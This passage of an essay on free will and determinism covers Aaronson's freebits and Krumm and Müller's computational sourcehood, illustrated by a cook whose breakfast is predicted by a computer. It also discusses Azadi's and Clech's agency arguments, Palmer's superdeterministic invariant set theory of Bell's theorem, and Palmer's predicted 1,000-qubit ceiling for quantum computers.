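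Palmer also connects small events on Earth with the rest of the universe, but he keeps the past fixed and asks what that means for experimenters' choices. Aaronson uses freebits to challenge line 4 of the consequence argument, that nobody has a choice about the remote past. He agrees that nobody can alter facts that left a mark, such as whether a dinosaur kicked a particular stone. But he denies that the exact quantum state of a photon that hit the dinosaur's tail must already be settled. Many such states are consistent with every record of the past, and a present choice may help select among them.

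Some determinists object that unpredictability is only a limit on our knowledge, not a fact about nature. Aaronson replies that the word "determined" can be stretched until it means nothing, as when a believer says that every event is written in an encyclopedia that only God can read. He thinks determination threatens freedom only if somebody could, at least in principle, use it to make a prediction, so he treats unpredictability as necessary for freedom. The honest official is not a clear counterexample, because her colleagues can predict one refusal but not everything she will ever say and do. But if a machine in the next room did predict all of it by following each of her reasons in turn, a compatibilist would still ask how that made her less free.

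Aaronson does not treat unpredictability as sufficient for free will. When a reader asked whether his dog had free will, since its next move was always uncertain, Aaronson replied that he would ascribe Knightian unpredictability "even to a gerbil".

Aaronson says he is sceptical of the whole proposal, but one of its attractions is that research could refute it. It would fail if neuroscientists found that a person's behaviour depends only on features of the brain that they can measure without damaging it. The supply of freebits is another weak point. In the same discussion, a reader objected that the oldest light in the universe comes from a hot plasma that physicists understand well, and that this plasma stands between us and anything earlier. Aaronson said that he had worried a lot about this, and that if the objection holds, that light cannot carry freebits. He was also wary of proposing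 new particles to carry them, since any that affected brains often enough should already have turned up in experiments.

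## Computational sourcehood: must every correct prediction contain the agent?

Aaronson looks for something in a person that no predictor could copy. The physicists Krumm and Müller allow the predictor a perfect copy and ask whether it could predict correctly without one. They conjecture that for many processes it could not, because any computation that reproduces the process's outputs must contain a representation of the process. They call this property computational sourcehood and suggest that a process with this property is the source of its own behavior.

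### John the cook

Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, imagine an emotional cook named John who decides each morning what to make for breakfast. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he makes pho in memory of his travels in Vietnam. In their story, physics is deterministic and a computer can simulate it exactly. One evening a machine built around John's home scans everything inside, including his brain. The experimenters lock the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and the computer works out what he will do the next morning.

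John makes the omelette, which is also the computer's answer. The experimenters tell him that his thoughts that morning had no effect on the decision, since what happened in the safe depended only on the state of his apartment the night before.

The computer might finish half an hour before breakfast or, given the limits on speed that Wolfram and Lloyd describe, a week after it. If it finishes late, the experimenters can still open the safe in front of John and show him an answer that nobody could have adjusted. A correct answer has the same implications for his freedom in both cases, so the computer's speed is the wrong test of whether its prediction bears on that freedom.

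It matters how the computer predicted the omelette. If it used a drastic shortcut or some unrelated method, John has reason to worry that his thoughts played no part in his choice. But perhaps every computer that predicts his breakfasts correctly has to go through something that corresponds to remembering his wife. In that case, the experimenters reproduced those thoughts to make their prediction, even though they told him the thoughts did not matter.

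This test handles the case of the judge who let rule 30 decide the verdict better than irreducibility does. A predictor can get the verdict by computing the rule 30 cell without reading the file, so the judge's reading of the file was not part of the verdict's source.

Aaronson makes a similar argument in *PHYS771 Lecture 18* about Newcomb's paradox, in which a predictor that has never been wrong fills a box with money only if it foresees that you will leave a second box alone. You could base your choice on anything, such as the number of letters in your first-grade teacher's name, so the predictor has to know everything about you. Aaronson concludes that it must in effect create another copy of you. Rougher predictions don't need a copy. Aaronson's simple program for guessing which of two keys people would press next was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time for nearly everyone. It was right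 exactly half the time for one student, who said he "just used his free will".

### The conjecture

A program that prints "omelette" correctly predicts John's breakfast on one morning without containing any trace of him. The conjecture therefore concerns universal machines, which have to work for every program and every input. John is a Turing machine T, and the state of his apartment in the evening is its input x. The computer in the safe is a universal machine U, so given x and a description p_T of T, it computes U(p_T, x) = T(x).

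Krumm and Müller conjecture that there is a large class of machines that every universal machine must simulate step by step. On most inputs, a universal machine that reproduces the output of a machine T in this class passes through exact copies of T's successive states, in some encoding. If John belongs to this class, every general-purpose computer that correctly predicts what he eats for breakfast contains his thoughts. Irreducibility implies only that no computation gets the answer substantially faster than John does, whereas the conjecture also applies to computations that take a million times longer.

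Textbook universal machines work like this. In one designed by the computer scientist Fred Hennie, one stretch of tape holds T's table of instructions and another holds the contents of T's tape, with a marker at the position of T's head. In each cycle the machine finds the instruction for T's current state and symbol, changes the simulated tape accordingly and moves the marker. Anyone who knows the layout can read T's complete state at the start of each cycle. The hard part is to show that every universal machine works this way, however strange its design.

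### The simulation preorder

Making the conjecture exact requires defining what it means for one computation to contain another. Krumm and Müller use a read-out function, which takes a complete state of one machine and returns either a state of another machine or a blank. A machine T′ simulates T if a single permitted read-out function recovers T's whole history from that of T′, for every input. Applying the function to each state of T′ in turn and discarding the blanks must leave T's states in the right order. For example, if T passes through states a, b and c, the function might turn seven states of T′ into a, blank, blank, b, blank, c, blank.

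This relation is a preorder, meaning that every machine simulates itself and that a simulation of a simulation of T also simulates T. Older definitions, such as Robin Milner's from 1971, match each step of T with one step of the other machine, which is too strict here because a universal machine takes many steps to carry out one of T's.

The simplest formal conjecture, that every universal machine simulates every T, is false. Suppose a program reads an input of n digits, calculates the 2ⁿ-th prime number, and halts without printing anything. One can alter a universal machine so that it recognises this program and halts at once. Its output is still correct, because the program prints nothing, but it has not calculated any primes. Adding unused internal states to the program gives infinitely many variants that the altered machine can bypass in the same way. Krumm and Müller therefore limit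 the conjecture to a class that leaves out trivial and extremely inefficient machines, but they do not define the class.

### Read-outs that do too much or too little

They also have to decide which read-out functions to permit. If they permit only the identity function, a machine simulates only machines that behave identically to it at every step. The conjecture then fails immediately, because U's tape holds p_T as well as x from the beginning.

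If every computable read-out function is permitted, the definition becomes worthless. Consider a clock machine, which ignores its input and adds one mark to its tape at each step. Its state contains the untouched input x and the number of marks, t. A read-out function can run T on x for t steps and return the result, so by the definition the clock simulates every machine. Similarly, suppose the safe contained only the scan of John's apartment and a ticking clock, and a technician used both to work out on paper what John would be doing at that moment. Her notes would match him perfectly, although nothing in the safe would correspond to a thought.

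Requiring the read-out function to be fast does not rule out this trick, because the function needs at least enough time to read the t marks, and in that time it can run t steps of T.

Fast read-out functions can also be too weak to recover a simulated state. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that simulates T faithfully but keeps T's working memory encrypted, storing each cell's content XORed with a key bit for that cell. If the memory reads 1011 and the key is 0110, the machine stores 1101. At each step it computes the key bits for the cells it needs, decrypts and encrypts those cells, and erases its intermediate work. By the time hierarchy theorem, the key can be chosen so that its nth bit can be computed in at most about 4ⁿ steps but not, in general, in about 2ⁿ. The machine is extremely slow, though that no longer counts against it. A read-out function needs the key to nearly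 every cell to recover T's whole state, so it cannot be simple, even though the machine really does go through T's states.

This argument is informal. It assumes that the read-out function does not run T itself, that the machine's temporary working gives no real help with the rest of the key, and that T's memory cannot be worked out without decrypting it. The last assumption fails when T is the clock, because all its marks are the same and one only has to count them.

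A limit on running time therefore permits a function that runs the simulation itself but excludes one that actually reads a simulation already there. Krumm and Müller note that Zwirn and Delahaye used such a limit to define irreducibility.

### From simplicity to structure

Their final proposal drops the demand for speed and requires read-out functions to preserve structure. If a state of U represents a state of T, then every slightly different state of T must be represented by some slightly different state of U. Hennie's machine meets this condition because changing one symbol in T's memory changes a few symbols on its tape. The encrypted machine seems to meet it too, because flipping one bit of T's memory flips one stored bit.

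The clock fails. Suppose that T halts on some ten-digit input after printing 2¹⁰⁰ digits. Changing any one of those digits gives a neighbouring state, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ neighbours to represent. The clock's state is only an input and a count. If the distance between two clock states is the number of input digits that differ plus the difference between their counts, then fewer than 2¹⁰⁺³ᵏ clock states lie within distance k of the original. For k = 30 that is fewer than 2¹⁰⁰, so at least one neighbour of T's state needs a clock state more than 30 away. For longer inputs, the distance grows faster than any computable function.

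Krumm and Müller admit that counting changed symbols is probably the wrong way to measure closeness. With modern ciphers, changing one bit of a message changes about half the bits of the encrypted block. A machine that encrypted John's entire memory as one block would therefore fail the test, though it would contain his thoughts just as the machine that encrypts bit by bit does. Krumm and Müller suggest measuring similarity of function instead, perhaps with tools from category theory, the mathematics of structure-preserving maps. They have not yet defined this similarity, so the conjecture remains unsettled.

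### The 2021 and 2023 versions

The January 2021 preprint already contained John, the clock and the encrypted machine. In the version published in June 2023 as "Free agency and determinism", Krumm and Müller are more cautious about the philosophy. They write "free agency" instead of "free will" to avoid suggesting conscious deliberation or moral responsibility, and they present John only as motivation for a technical question.

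Krumm and Müller also strengthened the conjecture in 2023. In the 2021 version, each universal machine had to simulate a large and varied set of machines, but the set could differ from one universal machine to the next. They noted then that John might pass the test for many universal machines but not for all. The 2023 version requires a single set that passes for every universal machine. The philosophical argument needs this stronger claim, because if even one computer could predict John's breakfasts correctly without representing him, the experimenters could have put that computer in the safe.

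The stronger claim is also easier to refute, because the formal definition requires a match on every input. If a machine in the class runs much longer on some input than it takes to read the input and write the answer, that answer can be built into a universal machine, which then prints it immediately. The altered machine is still universal, but on this input it halts too soon to have gone through all of the other machine's states. So the formal conjecture, taken literally, is false for any interesting class. The informal conjecture avoids this problem because it requires a match only on most inputs, and the formal definition could be relaxed in the same way.

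That would not deal with programs that do the same job by different methods. A universal machine can recognise a program that runs rule 30 row by row and run the one that works diagonal by diagonal instead. The row-by-row program is then not in the class unless some structure-preserving function can recover the rows, although it is neither trivial nor very inefficient. Nobody knows whether John is in the class, because nobody knows whether some quite different process would always choose the same breakfasts.

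### John or the copy?

If the conjecture is true and John is in the class, the safe contains a second set of his thoughts, which raises the question of whether John or the copy is the source of the breakfast. Krumm and Müller avoid the choice by identifying John with the functionally relevant structures in his brain, not with the matter that carries them. On this view, the same agent is in both the kitchen and the safe, and that agent produced both results.

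A simpler answer is that John's thoughts are the source of the breakfast, while the copy's thoughts are the source of the printout. If the experimenters had altered a memory in the safe, the computer might have printed "pho" while John went on making his omelette. Altering the memory in his head would have changed the breakfast. John doesn't need the conjecture to be the source of his breakfast. As with the woman deciding about the job abroad, his grief could help cause the outcome even if some unrelated method could have predicted it. The conjecture would help him mainly against the experimenters, by showing that their own evidence depends on his thoughts.

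Aaronson uses the copy to solve Newcomb's paradox. While you deliberate, you cannot tell whether you are the original or the predictor's simulation, and if you are the simulation, your choice determines what goes into the box. John is in the same position as he thinks about breakfast. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) defends a view on which his uncertainty may not be about anything. On that view, it makes sense to think of yourself as being specifically inside a simulation only if information gets in from outside, for example when somebody intervenes, and no information gets into a sealed safe.

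### The incompatibilist's reply

An incompatibilist can accept all this and still deny that John is free. The laws of nature and the state of the apartment the evening before determined that he would make the omelette. If every simulation has to include his memory of his wife, that shows that the past produced the omelette by way of the memory, not that he could have made anything else.

Jérôme Clech, a French air force colonel who researches strategy, replies to Krumm and Müller in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026). Clech distinguishes an act that comes from an agent's own reasons and control mechanisms from an act whose ultimate source is the agent. An agent is the ultimate source of an act only if the complete earlier conditions did not already settle it. Clech's remark that "an expensive determination is still a determination" applies better to Wolfram and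 Lloyd than to Krumm and Müller, whose argument does not depend on how much computation a prediction takes. But Clech also holds that even an unavoidable simulation of the agent does not make the agent the ultimate source if earlier causes fix what is simulated.

Manipulation makes the problem more vivid. Suppose neuroscientists had planted John's grief and his taste for maple syrup. Any computer that reproduced his breakfasts would have to represent the planted grief as fully as real grief, so John would be as much the computational source of the omelette as before. Yet many people would hesitate to say he chose it freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* sets out the general argument that an agent manipulated into an act is not free, even if he meets the compatibilist's conditions, and that an agent whom determinism leads to the same act is not relevantly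 different, so he is not free either.

In 2001 the philosopher Derk Pereboom gave the argument its best-known form. He begins with a man whose reasoning neuroscientists control from moment to moment. He then describes a man they programmed at the start of his life, a man shaped by a strict upbringing, and finally a man in an ordinary deterministic world. Pereboom challenges compatibilists to say at which step the man becomes free. They may answer with Dennett's distinction between causing and controlling. That may be a good reply, but it concerns where John's grief came from, and computational sourcehood depends only on what the grief now does.

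### Azadi's route from autonomy to undecidability

Poria Azadi builds a much larger theory on these ideas in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025). Its main theorem is that if a system is autonomous, then some question about its future behaviour is undecidable. Clech describes the theory as deriving autonomous behaviour from undecidability and irreducibility, and the paper's title suggests the same, but the theorem derives undecidability from autonomy.

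Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it has internal states that do not depend only on its present input, its actions come partly from its own internal logic, and it can both sense and change its environment. The proof uses the environment as an unlimited tape and takes the agent's logic to be the table of a universal Turing machine, so whether the agent ever reaches a halting state is undecidable. But the definition does not require that particular logic. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21, and in between remembers what it was last doing, meets all three conditions, and its behaviour is easy to predict. An earlier theorem also assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, which would exclude the thermostat, but the main theorem as stated does not.

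Azadi then argues that undecidability implies irreducibility, because a shortcut would let us decide the undecidable question. But, as with Moore's particle, quick answers about single moments would not settle a question about an endless future. The definition of irreducibility is also faulty. It requires the shortest program that turns the input into the output to have about as many symbols as the process takes steps. The process's own program already turns the input into the output and has a fixed length, so no process whose running time grows without limit can meet the requirement.

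The theory defines computational sourcehood by two conditions. Every accurate prediction must preserve the causal organisation of the agent's computation, and the agent must have certain biological features, such as harnessing energy to maintain itself and using codes like the genetic code. Azadi offers the brain and the developing embryo as examples but does not prove that either meets the first condition, which is the one Krumm and Müller were trying to prove.

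### Clech's conditional proof that P differs from NP

Clech begins with agency and derives a result about computation from it. An act of what Clech calls substantive agency chooses among at least two coherent options. Earlier causes do not fix which one, and nothing connected with the decision already contains an exact forecast of it. The agent, rather than chance or outside interference, is the source of the choice. Three further premises connect this with computation:

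- Adding a device that forecasts the choice without influencing it does not change whether the act is free.
- For any method that runs in polynomial time, the limit that defines the class P, somebody could in principle build such a device.
- Every completed choice leaves a short record that one can check in polynomial time, and no valid record exists for an option the agent did not choose.

Suppose a polynomial-time method could work out every choice from complete earlier data. By the second premise, someone could build it into a device that forecasts the choice without influencing it. An exact forecast would then exist before the act, so the act would not be substantively free. But by the first premise, the device makes no difference to whether the act is substantively free. This is a contradiction, so no such method exists.

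The premise about records connects the argument with the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. It is not known whether every problem in NP is also in P. If P and NP were the same, one could quickly find the valid record of any choice by fixing its digits one at a time, checking at each point whether some valid record begins that way. The record would then quickly reveal the choice, which the previous step ruled out. So if such agents exist and satisfy all the premises, P differs from NP.

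A month earlier, in *Computational free will as global selection*, Clech (2026) had assumed that no polynomial-time method can anticipate the choices. The newer argument derives this, but it does not prove that P differs from NP, and Clech does not claim that human choices satisfy the premises. Observation could not show that they do, because a finite number of observed choices cannot rule out an efficient method for infinitely many. Clech acknowledges that the premise about devices ignores deadlines. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but on any sizeable input it would finish long after the act.

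The first premise is also in tension with the ban on forecasts. If a device that merely forecasts a choice does the agent no harm, it is hard to see why a forecast's existence should make the choice unfree. Krumm and Müller would give up the ban, since for them it doesn't matter whether the computer in the safe finishes before or after breakfast. Clech exempts a forecast wholly isolated from the decision, but if an experimenter could read the answer while John was still deciding, his choice of the omelette would no longer count as substantively free, even if nobody told him the answer.

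## Palmer on choice, Bell's theorem and predestination

In objecting to Krumm and Müller, Clech assumes that earlier conditions had already settled what John would cook. Palmer accepts determinism but rejects this version of it, in which the past comes first and the future follows. He reached his view through Bell's theorem, a result about pairs of particles that rules out most deterministic accounts of quantum physics.

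### What Bell's theorem shows

Suppose a source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Each sets a detector to one of two directions, labelled 0 and 1, and gets the result +1 or −1. Neither can predict a single result, but the two results are related. With one common kind of pair, they are always opposite when both detectors point the same way.

The obvious explanation is that the particles left the source with hidden properties that determine how each would respond to either setting. Let A₀ and A₁ be the results Alice would get with settings 0 and 1, and B₀ and B₁ the results Bob would get. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that such an explanation limits how strongly the results can be related. A version from 1969 uses the quantity

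A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

Since B₀ and B₁ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The total for any pair is then 2 or −2, so the average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to about 2.83, and experiments have found averages above 2.

The calculation assumes locality, which here means that Alice's result does not depend on the setting of Bob's distant detector. Bohm's version of quantum mechanics stays deterministic by giving up this assumption.

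The calculation also assumes measurement independence, which means that the hidden properties are statistically the same whatever the settings. In symbols, ρ(λ | x, y) = ρ(λ), where λ stands for the hidden properties, x and y for the settings, and ρ for probability. The assumption is needed because Alice and Bob can measure each pair with only one combination of settings, so they estimate the four averages from four separate batches of pairs. Without it, a local theory can exceed the limit. Suppose every pair measured with both settings at 1 had A₁ = +1 and B₁ = −1, while in all other pairs every result would be +1. The four averages would then give 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4.

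Determinism alone does not violate measurement independence. The past may fix both a coin toss in London and the sex of a baby born in Sydney, yet the two remain statistically unrelated. Theories that give up measurement independence are called superdeterministic, a word Bell introduced.

### Zombies, goblins and the millionth digit

Critics object that something would have to match the particles to the settings. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (Waegell and McQueen, 2025) illustrates this with goblins that inspect each pair and then tamper with the experimenters' brains, so that nobody chooses a setting that would expose the trick. The physicist Anton Zeilinger complained that nature could then guide our questions "such that we arrive at a false picture of nature". *Rethinking Superdeterminism* (Hossenfelder and Palmer, 2020), which defends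 such theories, summarises the charge as the claim that they turn experimenters into "mindless zombies". The worry extends to medicine, because a drug trial is worthless if the supposedly random choice of who gets the drug depends on who would have recovered anyway.

Bell discussed the assumption without mentioning human will. He supposed that two pseudo-random number generators choose the settings. These are deterministic programs whose output looks random. In his example, each output depends on whether the millionth digit of the input is odd or even. The past fixes that digit, but Bell thought it unlikely to be vital for anything else, including the particles. He therefore considered the setting free enough for the purpose, though he allowed that this reasonable idea might be wrong.

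### Settings that could not have been different

Palmer agrees that no chain of causes leads from the millionth digit to the particles. In *Superdeterminism without Conspiracy* he describes another way the digit might not be free. Bell assumed that changing only that digit, and leaving everything else in the universe as it was, gives another possible state of the universe. But if the universe must stay on an invariant set, as Palmer postulates, the altered state may lie in one of the set's gaps, and the laws of physics would then rule it out. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody can repeat the same moment with one digit changed.

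In Palmer's theory each pair has its own λ, which covers everything that bears on the measurement, however remote, except the two digits. If the actual settings are possible with that λ, some of the alternatives are not. At least one of the four products in Bell's sum then has no value, so the limit of 2 does not follow.

Real batches of particles can still be alike. In *Supermeasured*, Hance, Hossenfelder and Palmer (2021) imagine that λ is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. Four large batches would have almost the same spread of numbers, even though no number appeared in more than one batch. Palmer answers the worry about drug trials in the same way. Every patient is unique, but doctors compare groups by broad features such as age and sex, and measurement independence holds for broad descriptions of λ.

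### Rational quantum mechanics and the impossible triangle

The gaps come from Palmer's rational quantum mechanics, which represents a qubit as a string of L digits. The theory keeps the Schrödinger equation, the standard law for how quantum states change, but a state is defined only for measurement directions that meet certain conditions. If θ is the angle between the state's direction and the direction of measurement, cos²(θ/2) must be a fraction with denominator L, and a second angle must be a whole number of Lths of a full turn. A pair of particles becomes two strings. If L were 8 and the detectors were 60 degrees apart, the strings might be

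```
Alice:  + + + + − − − −
Bob:    + − − − + + + −
```

The pair's hidden relationship with the rest of the universe determines one position, the same in both strings. The results are opposite in six of the eight positions, which agrees with the 75 per cent that quantum mechanics predicts. If Bob turns his detector, his string changes but Alice's does not, so Palmer calls the theory local. The conditions apply to exact directions, but experimenters can choose only approximate ones, since even a passing gravitational wave changes the exact direction slightly. With L around 10¹⁰⁰, any patch of sky they could aim at contains allowed directions, so the conditions never stop them pointing a detector where they like.

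The impossible triangle shows why some alternatives are excluded. Bell's original proof uses three directions, which one can mark as points 1, 2 and 3 on a sphere. Suppose Alice measures along 1 and Bob along 2. The proof also needs the results that the same particles would have given for 1 with 3 and for 2 with 3, using the same exact directions. Let c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃ be the cosines of the angles between the directions, and φ the angle of the triangle at point 1. The cosine rule for a sphere is

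c₂₃ = c₁₂c₁₃ + √(1 − c₁₂²) √(1 − c₁₃²) cos φ.

Palmer's conditions require all three cosines to be fractions and φ to be a rational number of degrees. If the cosines are fractions, so is the last term, and squaring it shows that cos²φ and therefore cos 2φ are fractions too. By Niven's theorem, φ must then be a multiple of 30 or 45 degrees. (Palmer mentions only the multiples of 45.) A real experiment would practically never hit one of these angles exactly, so if 1 with 2 and 1 with 3 are possible for this pair, 2 with 3 is not. In the version with four settings, at least one of the three alternatives fails in the same way.

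### Free choice on the invariant set

Physicists often call measurement independence "Free Choice" because it seems to mean that Bob could have used the other setting on the same particles. Palmer (2019), in *Bell Inequality Violation with Free Choice and Local Causality*, replaces it with "Free Choice on the Invariant Set", which applies only to states on the set. Ordinary hidden-property theories satisfy this weaker condition and still stay within Bell's limit, since all their states are possible. Palmer's theory also satisfies the condition but exceeds the limit.

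In an online discussion, Palmer explained that the condition basically means nobody can choose to do what the laws of physics forbid. We do not consider ourselves unfree just because we cannot flap our arms and fly. Hance and colleagues add that nobody feels unfree for being unable to travel at a velocity involving the square root of −1.

These comparisons are not quite apt. Someone who flaps her arms finds out that she cannot fly, whereas Bob never meets an obstacle. He can turn his detector to either setting, but he could not have turned it differently while everything else in the universe stayed the same. Palmer concedes that nobody can tell in advance which choices would break the laws of physics, so he offers a more practical definition. In *Undecidability, Uncomputability and the Unity of Physics. Part 2* (2020), he defines free will as the absence of constraints that would prevent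 someone from doing what they want to do. This is a familiar compatibilist definition, and it works in any deterministic world, with or without an invariant set.

### Determinism without predestination

Palmer's 2024 paper goes further and denies that determinism makes a choice predestined. He replaces Bell's two generators with the brains of Alice and Bob and argues roughly as follows:

1. Brains are noisy. Colliding molecules help decide whether a neuron fires, and those collisions are sensitive to events as remote as the flap of the Andromedan butterfly. A model that uses only part of the data about the universe therefore cannot reliably predict what Alice and Bob will choose.
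2. Imagine two invariant sets that differ very slightly. For the given λ, one allows Alice and Bob to choose the same setting, and the other allows them to choose different settings. Before they choose, everything anybody has observed fits both sets.
3. Alice and Bob both choose 0. Only the first set now fits.
4. In the usual kind of deterministic theory, the starting conditions are separate from the laws, and together they predestine everything later. But if the basic law is the shape of the whole invariant set, it constrains earlier and later states together. The earlier state no more predestines the choice than the choice predestines the earlier state.
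5. Nobody can compute whether the earlier state was on the first set, or what Alice and Bob will choose given that state.
6. So the universe was on the first set all along, and it is also true that the act of choosing required it to be there.

Palmer concludes that the choices are free and that they can determine which states of the universe are consistent with the laws. He does not count this as a cause acting backwards in time, because the invariant set is a shape, and its parts have no order in time. He calls such laws "all-at-once" constraints, a term from the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam. A completed sudoku obeys its rules in a similar way. The upper rows may leave only one way to fill the bottom row, but the bottom row restricts the upper rows just as much, and neither produces the other.

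### How much depends on irreducibility

The first step does not depend on irreducibility in Wolfram's sense. The choices there are unpredictable because the predictor lacks data about a chaotic system, and a faster method of calculation would not supply that data. Palmer uses the word to mean that no part of the universe can emulate the whole, and this sense does cover the case.

The fourth step, which separates determinism from predestination, depends entirely on the all-at-once view. Palmer says that past and future are on an equal footing because the choice and membership of the set are both uncomputable or, in the finite version, computationally irreducible. But one could treat a single planet's elliptical orbit around its star as the basic law that constrains all its positions together. Past and future would then be on an equal footing, although the planet's future position is easy to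 calculate. Conversely, rule 30 appears to be irreducible, but that gives us no reason to think that its two-billionth row helps to determine its first.

Irreducibility does matter to the fifth step, because it keeps everyone from knowing which set the universe is on. If somebody could calculate this beforehand, she could announce that Alice and Bob would choose the same setting, and it would be hard to keep thinking of their choice as open. But her calculation would reveal the fact without creating it, just as the colleagues' forecast does not make the honest official refuse the bribe. Palmer also has not shown that membership of the set is irreducible.

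The all-at-once view challenges the consequence argument, in which van Inwagen assumes that nobody has a choice about the laws of nature. On Palmer's account, the laws and the choice have to fit each other. This goes a little further than Hoefer, Ismael and Loewer's point that physics gives the past no special power over the present. But Palmer's account gives people no special role. If Bell's generators determine the settings, the millionth digits single out the first set in the same sense as Alice and Bob did, and nobody thinks digits have free will. An incompatibilist can also reply that if the first set is the law at all times, Alice and Bob only revealed which law held.

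### Objections and replies

The philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote in 2014 that denying measurement independence would "undercut the whole scientific method". In an online debate with Palmer, he treated ρ as a frequency, so independence means each batch is a fair sample of all the pairs. Palmer replies that ρ cannot be a frequency if every λ is unique. In Palmer's theory, ρ is the probability of an individual λ under settings that nobody used, and real batches remain fair samples.

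Waegell and McQueen use this reply against Palmer. If real batches are fair samples, then measurement independence holds in the sense they think matters, and his 2024 theory is not superdeterministic. Bell's theorem then requires the theory to violate another of the theorem's assumptions. They argue that it violates locality, because if Alice and Bob choose freely and their choices help to select the state of the universe, something must combine two distant choices and produce matching results in both places.

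Palmer responds to this charge in his paper. He argues that any change at Bob's end that altered Alice's result without changing anything in her past would take the universe off the invariant set, so no possible event at Bob's end can affect her result. This is consistent, but it preserves locality by ruling out the cases in which one could look for a violation.

His 2026 account of the experimenters' freedom is harder to accept. In it, λ is independent of the approximate settings, which people choose, and depends only on the exact ones. The 2024 paper derives a violation of independence for approximate settings too, and Bell's theorem supports that earlier version. If λ includes whatever turns an approximate setting into an exact one, a local theory can exceed the limit only if λ is not independent of the approximate settings.

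Philosophers also disagree about whether superdeterminism threatens freedom more than determinism does. Baas and Le Bihan argued in 2023 that it gives compatibilists no extra reason to worry. Waegell and McQueen answer that this depends on the kind of compatibilist. Some compatibilists hold that Alice chose freely if she would have acted differently had she wanted to. In some superdeterministic theories, including the earlier version of Palmer's, she could have chosen another setting only with different particles, so by that definition she was not free to use it on the particles she measured. This limits her freedom only narrowly, and it does not affect compatibilists who define freedom as acting on desires one endorses.

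Adlam asked Palmer in 2020 how his theory escapes the charge of fine-tuning. She argued that if the universe may start in exactly the right state to stay on a fractal, one could instead build the settings and results of every future Bell experiment directly into the starting state, without a fractal. Palmer compared the invariant set to the Tardis, the time machine in Doctor Who that is small outside and spacious inside, because a fractal can have zero volume and still contain as many points as the whole space around it. He also appealed to the p-adic distance, which puts impossible states far from possible ones.

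This explains why the set need not count as small, but not why its shape produces these particular correlations. Sen (2021), in *Analysis of the superdeterministic Invariant-set theory in a hidden-variable setting*, accepts that the usual fine-tuning argument does not apply directly, because Palmer treats the unwanted starting states as impossible. Sen's objection is that if Bob has N detectors, all pointing in the same chosen direction, and picks one for each run, the starting conditions would then need correlations that grow without limit as N increases. Hance and colleagues attribute such correlations to the geometry of the possible states instead of the starting conditions, but they admit that the geometry may itself be fine-tuned.

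Aaronson asked when a great theory in physics had ever been "grudgingly accommodated" by its successor instead of being "gloriously explained and derived". Palmer answers that older theories are often singular limits of newer ones, meaning that some feature changes abruptly when a quantity reaches zero or infinity. The physicist Michael Berry gives the example of the theory of light rays, which is a singular limit of the theory of light waves. In Palmer's theory the gaps remain for every finite L and vanish only when L is infinite, which gives ordinary quantum mechanics. This relates the two theories but does not amount to a derivation. Rational quantum mechanics keeps the Schrödinger equation and restricts its states, and Hance and colleagues acknowledged that invariant set theory had no law of motion of its own.

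### A test with quantum computers

Bell experiments cannot decide between Palmer's theory and quantum mechanics, because both predict the same frequencies. In the 2024 version, one could also make the number of digits large enough to fit any experiment. Since 2025 he has tied that number to gravity, and as a result he predicts a ceiling of at most about 1,000 qubits for quantum computers.

Palmer made this prediction in *Rational Quantum Mechanics*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in March 2026. *The 1,000-Qubit Ceiling That Probably Isn't* (2026) reports that some security professionals took the prediction as a reason to delay replacing encryption that quantum computers might break. Palmer told the University of Oxford that finding a successor to quantum mechanics would be an extraordinarily good outcome for all the work on quantum computing.

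Even a ceiling near the predicted size would not show that laws constrain the past and the future together, since Palmer's conditions on fractions could also hold in a universe whose starting conditions came first. If no ceiling appears, Palmer's explanation of Bell's theorem will fail, but his distinction between determinism and predestination will be unaffected because it does not depend on quantum mechanics.
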